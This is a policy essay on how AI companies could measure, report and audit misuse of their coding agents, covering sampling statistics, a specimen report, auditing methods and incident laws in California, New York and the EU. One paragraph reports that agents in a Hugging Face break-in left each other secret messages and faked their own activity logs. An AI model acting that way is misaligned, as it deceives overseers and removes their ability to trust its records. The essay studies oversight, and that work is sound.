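In the example, each unflagged session in the sample stands for about 500 others, so each harmless session mislabeled as a violation adds about 500 to the estimate of missed violations. If reviewers mislabel just 0.1% of harmless sessions, they will report 20 violations in a sample of 20,000 that contains none. The company would then estimate that it had missed almost 10,000 violations when it had missed none. Its measured detection rate would be 2,000 ÷ 12,000, or 17%.

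OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can significantly change its mental health figures because the conversations it counts are so rare. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Deciding whether a session is hacking or legitimate security testing may be no easier.

False alarms are fairly easy to fix, since a second reviewer has to check only 20 sessions. Missed violations are harder to fix because they could be anywhere in the other 19,980. If reviewers recognize every violation among the flagged sessions but only half of those among the unflagged ones, the upper limit for missed violations doubles to 3,000, and the lower limit for the detection rate falls from 57% to 40%. A company can measure how often its reviewers recognize violations by planting known violations and counting how many they catch.

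A report needs more than one overall error rate, because mistakes cluster by subject. When Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with ratings by Claude, they found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An average could hide the fact that a company does very well on malware but badly on fraud in Portuguese.

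### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture offers a second estimate that doesn't require anyone to read thousands of harmless sessions. Biologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For misuse, the two catches are the company's list of campaigns and a list compiled by outsiders, such as security firms and victims.

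Say the company found 200 campaigns, outsiders found 50, and 20 are on both lists. The company had found 20 of the outsiders' 50, or 40%. If it found 40% of all campaigns too, then its 200 are 40% of the total:

estimated total = 200 × 50 ÷ 20 = 500.

The two lists contain 230 different campaigns, so about 270 of the estimated 500 would be on neither list. Allowing for chance alone, the plausible range for the total is roughly 340 to 640.

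The method assumes that being on one list makes a campaign neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Misuse breaks this assumption easily. In the following example, careless hackers are easier for the company to catch, and outsiders also find a larger share of them:

| | Careless hackers | Careful hackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Found by the company | 152 | 48 | 200 |
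| Found by outsiders | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Found by both | 19 | 1 | 20 |

The two lists have the same totals and overlap as before, so the estimate is still 500, but the true number is 1,400.

Tips distort the estimate as well. If the outsiders tell the company about all 50 of their campaigns, its list grows to 230 and the overlap to 50. The formula then gives 230 × 50 ÷ 50 = 230, which implies that the company's list includes every campaign. The report should therefore record who first flagged each campaign and when.

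Failing to match cases causes the opposite error. If ten of the 20 shared campaigns appear under different names and nobody notices, the estimate doubles to 1,000. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes a public exchange to combine signals from AI companies, cloud platforms and others. The exchange could give each campaign one shared identifier, but it wouldn't help with attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, because their campaigns could never be on an AI company's list. The same article predicts that more attackers will do this, so a fall in one company's figures might only mean that attackers had stopped using its models.

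Given these problems, the main estimate should come from sampling. Capture-recapture is still a useful check, especially if the company publishes the size of each list and how much they overlap, so that others can test different assumptions.

### What already exists

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed six principles for transparency reports by AI developers. The better reports from social platforms already followed three of them by gathering the information in one place, giving it a fixed structure and explaining the context. They usually didn't follow the other three, which require that someone other than the company decide what goes in, that all companies use the same format, and that companies explain how they produced each figure.

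The proposal has 100 items, but only a handful concern the enforcement of usage policies, and it doesn't cover how to count a campaign. Its rule on withheld information would help a great deal with agents. A company that won't disclose something should keep the field in the report, mark it as undisclosed and, if possible, explain why. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) later published a report for each developer it scored, with contents the developer had approved, and called the results "rudimentary forms" of what the proposal described.

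Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, solves a different part of the problem. It looks for patterns in conversations without having people read them:

1. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model describes each group, and Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

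In a test, Clio sorted almost 20,000 artificial conversations into broad subjects with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, 10 million conversations would cost less than $5,000, though long agent sessions would cost more than the short chats of 2024.

For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size and lets a few authorized employees trace results to accounts, which is how it caught the keyword network. But Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that something is absent. Clio could expose a fraud ring with thousands of similar chats, or reveal a type of misuse that has no classifier yet, but it can't replace the random sample.

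In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside research groups used the tool for their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose the questions and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The pilot included no data from Anthropic's Team, Enterprise or API customers, who matter most for agent misuse. Still, it shows that a company can let outsiders study usage without giving them the conversations.

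### Privacy, cost, attackers and gaming

Privacy is the most serious objection. A published count of campaigns reveals little about anyone, but producing it requires somebody to read the sampled sessions, and most of the people in the sample have done nothing wrong. The company could reduce the intrusion by having a model read the sessions first, so that people check only those the model flags as suspicious and a small random set of the rest. It could also withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, five campaigns.

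Written summaries pose a greater privacy risk than counts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could extract private information from Clio's summaries, in tests on a local copy with artificial medical chats. An audit by Imperial College London for Anthropic's pilot found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't consider an attacker like theirs. A misuse report should therefore publish counts in fixed categories and include free text only for cases that an investigator has checked.

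The cost would be modest for the largest companies. If two people each spend ten minutes labeling every one of the 21,000 sampled sessions, the work takes 7,000 hours. Two reports a year would need about eight full-time reviewers, plus engineers to build the system. Anthropic found even its small pilot slow and resource-intensive, partly because staff reviewed every result by hand. A start-up could sample fewer sessions and publish a wider range for its estimates.

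Publishing detection rates for each type of misuse might also help attackers. If a company announced that it catches 80% of malware development but 10% of fraud, fraudsters would be encouraged. Wei and Heim warn that sharing information about misuse may carry risks, whereas sharing information about accidents is essential for learning from them. In the pilot, Anthropic shared most of the categories that involved violations, and altered or removed only those that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. A similar compromise could work for detection rates, with a company publishing its overall rate and giving the rates for each category only to auditors.

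Gaming is harder to prevent because companies can manipulate almost every definition. A company might decide that a session ends after ten idle minutes instead of an hour. Ordinary users take breaks, so their sessions would split in two, but agents running an attack rarely stop. The number of sessions could double and prevalence fall by half without any change in behavior. A company could also count ten campaigns as one, or raise its detection rate by flagging far more sessions, which would leave its investigators with too many false alarms. Shared definitions would prevent some of this, and publishing the share of flags that turn out to be correct would expose excessive flagging.

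Incentives matter as much as definitions. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries and concluded that a system rarely works for both learning and punishment, because people who fear penalties report less. A company that faces fines for a high prevalence of misuse has a reason to look for it less carefully. It would be better to penalize companies for failing to measure misuse than for how much they find.

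### A specimen report

The following report covers a fictional company's coding agent from January to June. The company would publish a separate report for each of its other products. The sampling figures come from the earlier example, with allowance for chance variation in both groups.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 10,000,000 of 12,500,000 sessions (80%). Excludes 1,500,000 with zero data retention and 1,000,000 sold through cloud companies |
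| Denominators | 10,000,000 sessions; 400,000 active accounts |
| Prevalence | 0.014–0.041% of sessions, or 1,400–4,100 |
| Violations acted on | 1,200 sessions, at least 29% of all violating sessions |
| Label check | Reviewers recognized 45 of 50 planted violations; prevalence is not corrected for this |
| Actors and campaigns | 45 actors; 60 campaigns; 130 accounts |
| Violation category | Malware development 22 campaigns; network intrusion 18; fraud 15; other 5 |
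| Potential severity | Low 25; medium 20; high 12; critical 3 |
| Autonomy | Advice only 12; person approves each action 26; agent acts between approvals 17; no approvals 2; unknown 3 |
| Targets and outcomes | 210 targets: no access 120; access only 14; theft or damage 6; unknown 70 |
| How detected | Classifiers 31; company investigators 14; victims and security firms 8; other AI companies 6; press 1 |
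| Time to detection | Median 6 days; over 41 days for the slowest six campaigns |
| Action taken | 127 accounts closed, 3 of them later restored; 6 stolen accounts returned to their owners; 20 targets notified |
| Repeat actors | 11 of 45 banned before |
| Appeals | 9 appeals, 2 successful; a recheck of all 127 closures found 1 more mistake |
| Changes in definition | Unauthorized scanning counted from April 1. Under the old rule, violations acted on would be 1,080 |

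A reader could learn from this that bans failed to keep out about a quarter of the actors, and that outsiders alerted the company to 15 of the 60 campaigns. The reader could also learn much more about what the company missed from the "at least 29%" than from the proactive rates of over 95% that platforms have advertised, even though it looks poor beside them. The entry for outcomes is the weakest, because the company doesn't know what happened to a third of the targets and could find out only from the targets themselves.

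## Who would check the report and what the law requires

A company could put wrong figures in every field of such a report, and readers couldn't tell. Someone with access to the company's records would have to check the figures. California, New York and the European Union have passed AI laws that make developers report certain incidents, but these laws don't require totals for the misuse of agents or an audit of such totals.

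### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs written criteria to check the figures against. The criteria should be specific enough that two auditors would agree on, for instance, how many idle minutes end a session. They also have to be final before the reporting period begins, because a company that defines a session afterwards can pick the definition that gives the lowest prevalence. Somebody other than the company should write them, but Meta wrote the criteria that EY used to examine its figures.

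The auditor has to start early, because the company may delete most unflagged sessions before the half-year ends. Each month, the auditor should generate the random numbers that pick the sample, so that the company can't influence the selection. The company should keep the sampled sessions until the audit ends.

The company should also save the query that produced each figure, so that an auditor can rerun it on the same records and check that it gives the same number. If a figure depends on a classifier, the company also has to save the model version and its instructions, because an updated model may label the same session differently.

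An independent check is harder to arrange. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study what had happened. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the failure. They disclosed these limits, and their findings were still embarrassing for OpenAI, because agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But an auditor of a misuse report would need to ask the questions that OpenAI ruled out, such as when the company first noticed an attack and what it did next.

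### Which check suits which figure

Recalculation, the accountant's usual method, works for only some of the fields:

| Field | Suitable check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, such as bans and appeals | Recalculation from the company's records | Whether the bans were justified |
| Prevalence and detection rate | Blind relabelling and seeded test cases | Kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of |
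| Severity | Blind rating of case files for potential harm, and confirmation by victims for actual harm | Victims who don't know or won't answer |
| Attribution | Confidential review by a government or security firm with its own evidence | Errors that the reviewer shares or prefers not to correct |
| Coverage | Comparison with billing records and contracts | Models that run outside the company's systems |

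In blind relabelling, the auditor's reviewers label sessions without seeing the company's labels. This works well for flagged sessions, where violations are fairly common. It is weak for unflagged ones unless the auditor relabels nearly all of them. In the earlier example, the company sampled 20,000 of 9,950,000 unflagged sessions and found no violations. Suppose the sample really contained 28 violations and the company's reviewers missed them all. An auditor who relabelled a tenth of the sample would have a chance of about

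0.9²⁸ ≈ 5%

of drawing none of the 28 and confirming the company's result. Scaled up to the whole group, those 28 would mean about 14,000 missed violations. The company's detection rate would be about 13%, not the "at least 57%" that it calculated.

Seeded test cases, like the planted violations in the specimen report, are cheaper, and the auditor should write them. If the company's reviewers recognize 45 of 50, their true recognition rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. If they recognize 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. If the true rate is 85%, the upper limit on missed violations rises only from 1,500 to about 1,800.

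The result will probably make the company's detection look better than it is, because reviewers stay more alert when they see a violation in every hundred sessions than when they see none for days. The auditor's cases may also be easier to recognize than real ones. The auditor could reduce this problem by basing the cases on attacks that victims and security firms reported but the company never caught.

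An auditor can test the whole detection system in a similar way, by opening ordinary accounts and using the agent to attack a test network the auditor owns. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of OpenAI's reporting form worked on the same principle. The developer's managers would have to consent in advance, but its investigators shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor.

An auditor could check actual harm by writing in confidence to some of the 70 targets whose outcome is unknown in the specimen report. A victim's confirmation of a theft is strong evidence, but a denial is much weaker evidence, as in the Mexican case.

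Attribution often depends on evidence that a company can't publish, as Anthropic said about GTG-1002. A government agency could read that evidence and state publicly whether it agrees. Its statement would be most useful if the agency had no stake in the case. An American agency may be slow to dispute a report that blames China, and no government is likely to confirm that it ran a campaign itself.

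Coverage can be checked against invoices, which show how much customers used a model even when the company doesn't keep their prompts. If the misuse report covers 10 million sessions, listed as 80% of the total, but the invoices imply a total of 20 million, the 80% figure is wrong.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. For limited assurance, they mostly question staff, compare figures across periods and follow up anything odd. They then report that nothing came to their attention to suggest the figures are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, they also test the company's controls and trace a sample of figures back to the original records, and then state that the figures are fairly presented. Reasonable assurance costs more and still doesn't guarantee that every figure is right.

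EY's opinion on Meta took the positive form, but it did not cover how Meta labelled posts. The level of assurance describes only how thoroughly an auditor examined something, so a reader also has to find out what the auditor examined. A misuse report could sensibly use different levels for different fields, with reasonable assurance for totals, coverage and the sampling procedure, limited assurance for severity, and none for attribution unless somebody with independent evidence has reviewed it.

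"Materially" also needs a definition. An accountant might treat an error of less than 5% as too small to matter. Under that threshold, a company could leave out two of 60 campaigns, even if one of the two was an attack on a power grid. The criteria should treat the omission of any critical campaign as material.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

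- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and that the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
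- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Ordinary misuse of agents falls well short of this. As far as anyone knows, neither the thefts from Mexican agencies nor GTG-1002's espionage injured anyone. Even an attack that caused $2 billion in damage might not count if a hacker supervised the agent closely, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when there is no meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators, for example, approved the main steps. This exemption makes the law poorly suited to measuring misuse.

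Developers must report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering an incident, or to a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The law sets no such fine for smaller developers.

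The Hugging Face attack was the first prominent test. A Cal OES official told state legislators on August 10, 2026, that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm that didn't happen here. The fourth requires deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and they thought the higher risk would be harder to show. The finding that agents had faked their logs, which came out after the hearing, makes deception easier to show but doesn't settle whether the risk was materially higher.

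Arnold and Llerena point out a circular problem: a company doesn't have to report until it knows whether a model deceived it and how dangerous that was, but reports are meant to help the government find this out. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The first yearly report may therefore contain few incidents or none, after a year in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organizations. A reader who doesn't know the definition could take that as good news.

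Outsiders also have few ways to tell whether companies obey the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Fortune (2026) reported that when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

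New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to the privacy association IAPP, and the two now define a critical safety incident identically. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by prolonging its own investigation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, and its regulators can write detailed rules, whereas California relies on its legislature to update the definitions.

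New York's reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and they too are exempt from public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general added an AI enforcement unit.

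Neither California nor New York requires outside audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030 of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois, whose SB 315 uses the same definition of an incident, is the first state to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. A proposed second version of New York's law would require state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These requirements could create a profession of AI auditors, but audits of safety practices won't check misuse totals, which no developer has to publish.

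### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

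The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and its code of practice sets deadlines. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. According to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must also look for incidents in news reports and research, and keep their records for at least five years. An auditor could learn far more from this material than from California's short statement.

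| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
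| What becomes public | Anonymized yearly totals | Individual reports stay confidential | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Ordinary agent misuse | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the harm is serious |

A developer would have to report to the AI Office if criminals used its agent to shut down a Spanish power company, but probably not if they used it to send a thousand phishing emails. In all three systems, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident. A developer may never hear from a victim that, like Hugging Face, can't tell whose model attacked it. A company that looks for misuse less carefully will therefore have less to report, and the laws don't set a minimum detection rate.

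China's rules come closest to covering everyday misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, they require generative AI providers to report users' misuse to the authorities. But the rules mainly concern unlawful content, and the state decides what is unlawful, so they are an awkward model for measuring crime.

### Federal bills and voluntary schemes

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database for voluntary reports of AI incidents, but Congress didn't pass their bill. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI. Under California's SB 53, Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require companies to report to California. The state could then stop receiving reports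 from companies.

Two voluntary schemes partly fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement was being used, and found no public sign that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies. The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, published in 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. The framework would help countries describe the same case consistently, but it covers incidents one at a time and has no denominators, so it can't show how common misuse is.

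### X Corp. v. Bonta

An American law that required public misuse reports would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The closest precedent concerns AB 587, a 2022 California law. It required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined five categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts in those categories they had flagged and acted on. The attorney general would publish the reports.

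X sued in 2023 and lost in the trial court. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that X was likely to win. California had argued for the lenient test that courts apply when a business must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The court held that the reports weren't commercial speech, because they went beyond the terms of a transaction and made companies take a position on contested political questions. It applied the strictest test, and the provisions failed. The requirement to report numbers failed along with the requirement to report definitions, because both depended on the same categories. In February 2025 California settled, agreeing not to enforce those provisions and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal costs. The duty to publish terms of service stayed in force.

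A requirement to report counts of hacking and fraud would probably have a better chance in court. Breaking into a computer network is a crime, and a company that reports 18 such campaigns takes no side in a public controversy. The court also suggested that California could have asked for less, for example by asking whether a company moderates a category without requiring it to define the category publicly. A legislature could take its definitions from criminal law and require only numbers.

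Two serious difficulties remain. A court might decide that even a purely factual report isn't commercial speech if it has little to do with what a customer is buying, and then apply the strict test again. AI companies could also argue that separating hacking from legitimate security testing takes judgment. That argument seems weaker, since judging whether someone had permission to enter a network is very different from judging whether a post is racist. Courts in other regions may be more lenient. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit accepted a Texas law that required platforms to publish moderation totals, though the Supreme Court later vacated the judgment for other reasons.

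Covert propaganda is the riskiest category to include, because "foreign political interference" was one of the five categories in AB 587. A law could reduce the risk by having companies count accounts whose operators lie about who they are, regardless of what the accounts post. Facebook's rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior takes this approach. Keeping the reports confidential wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A month before the X ruling, the same court blocked a California children's privacy law that required companies to assess harmful content in reports to the state, even though those reports didn't have to be public.

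Securities law can also push companies to disclose misuse accurately. Anthropic disclosed the share of its revenue that came from rule-breaking customers because it was preparing to sell shares, and companies can be sued for misleading investors. But investors need to know about misuse that affects profits, and a devastating attack by a customer who pays $20 a month may not affect profits.

### Who should receive the reports

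A public report with an outside audit would probably be the most informative option. Researchers could compare companies, customers could see how often bans are wrong, and an auditor would have tested the labels that prevalence figures depend on. The main risk is that an auditor who depends on the company for fees and access would accept limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research. A state could appoint the auditor and bill the company, but it would still need someone able to judge whether an agent's session was an attack or a security test.

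Confidential reporting to a regulator, with public summaries, lets companies hand over evidence they would not publish, such as victims' names. The regulator could also notice that three companies had each reported part of the same campaign. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Companies know most about the risks, so the law relies on them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. States could also pool the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through an existing platform for financial regulators.

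This design fails if the regulator can't process the reports or the summaries reveal almost nothing. An office that hired its first full-time employee in September would struggle to check the work of several AI companies. So few companies are covered that removing every detail that might identify one could leave little more than a number in a summary. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make the regulators themselves look bad. They cite the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, which airlines and pilots trust partly because NASA doesn't regulate them. A similar body for AI might learn of more cases, but it couldn't punish a company that didn't report.

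An industry clearing house would be the fastest of the three. If OpenAI saw a hacker planning an attack and Anthropic saw the same hacker writing the malware, they could match their records within hours and warn the target. But the members would decide what to share and would have no duty to tell the public anything, so outsiders could know no more than they do now even if the clearing house were excellent at stopping attacks. It would also get no information from companies that don't join.

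The designs suit different fields of the report, so a government could use more than one. Totals, coverage and prevalence belong in a public, audited report. Evidence about attackers and victims belongs with a confidential body, and urgent technical traces belong in the clearing house. A legislature worried about the First Amendment could begin by requiring companies to keep a random sample of sessions and let an independent auditor examine it. That would compel much less speech than AB 587 did and preserve the records any later public report would need.
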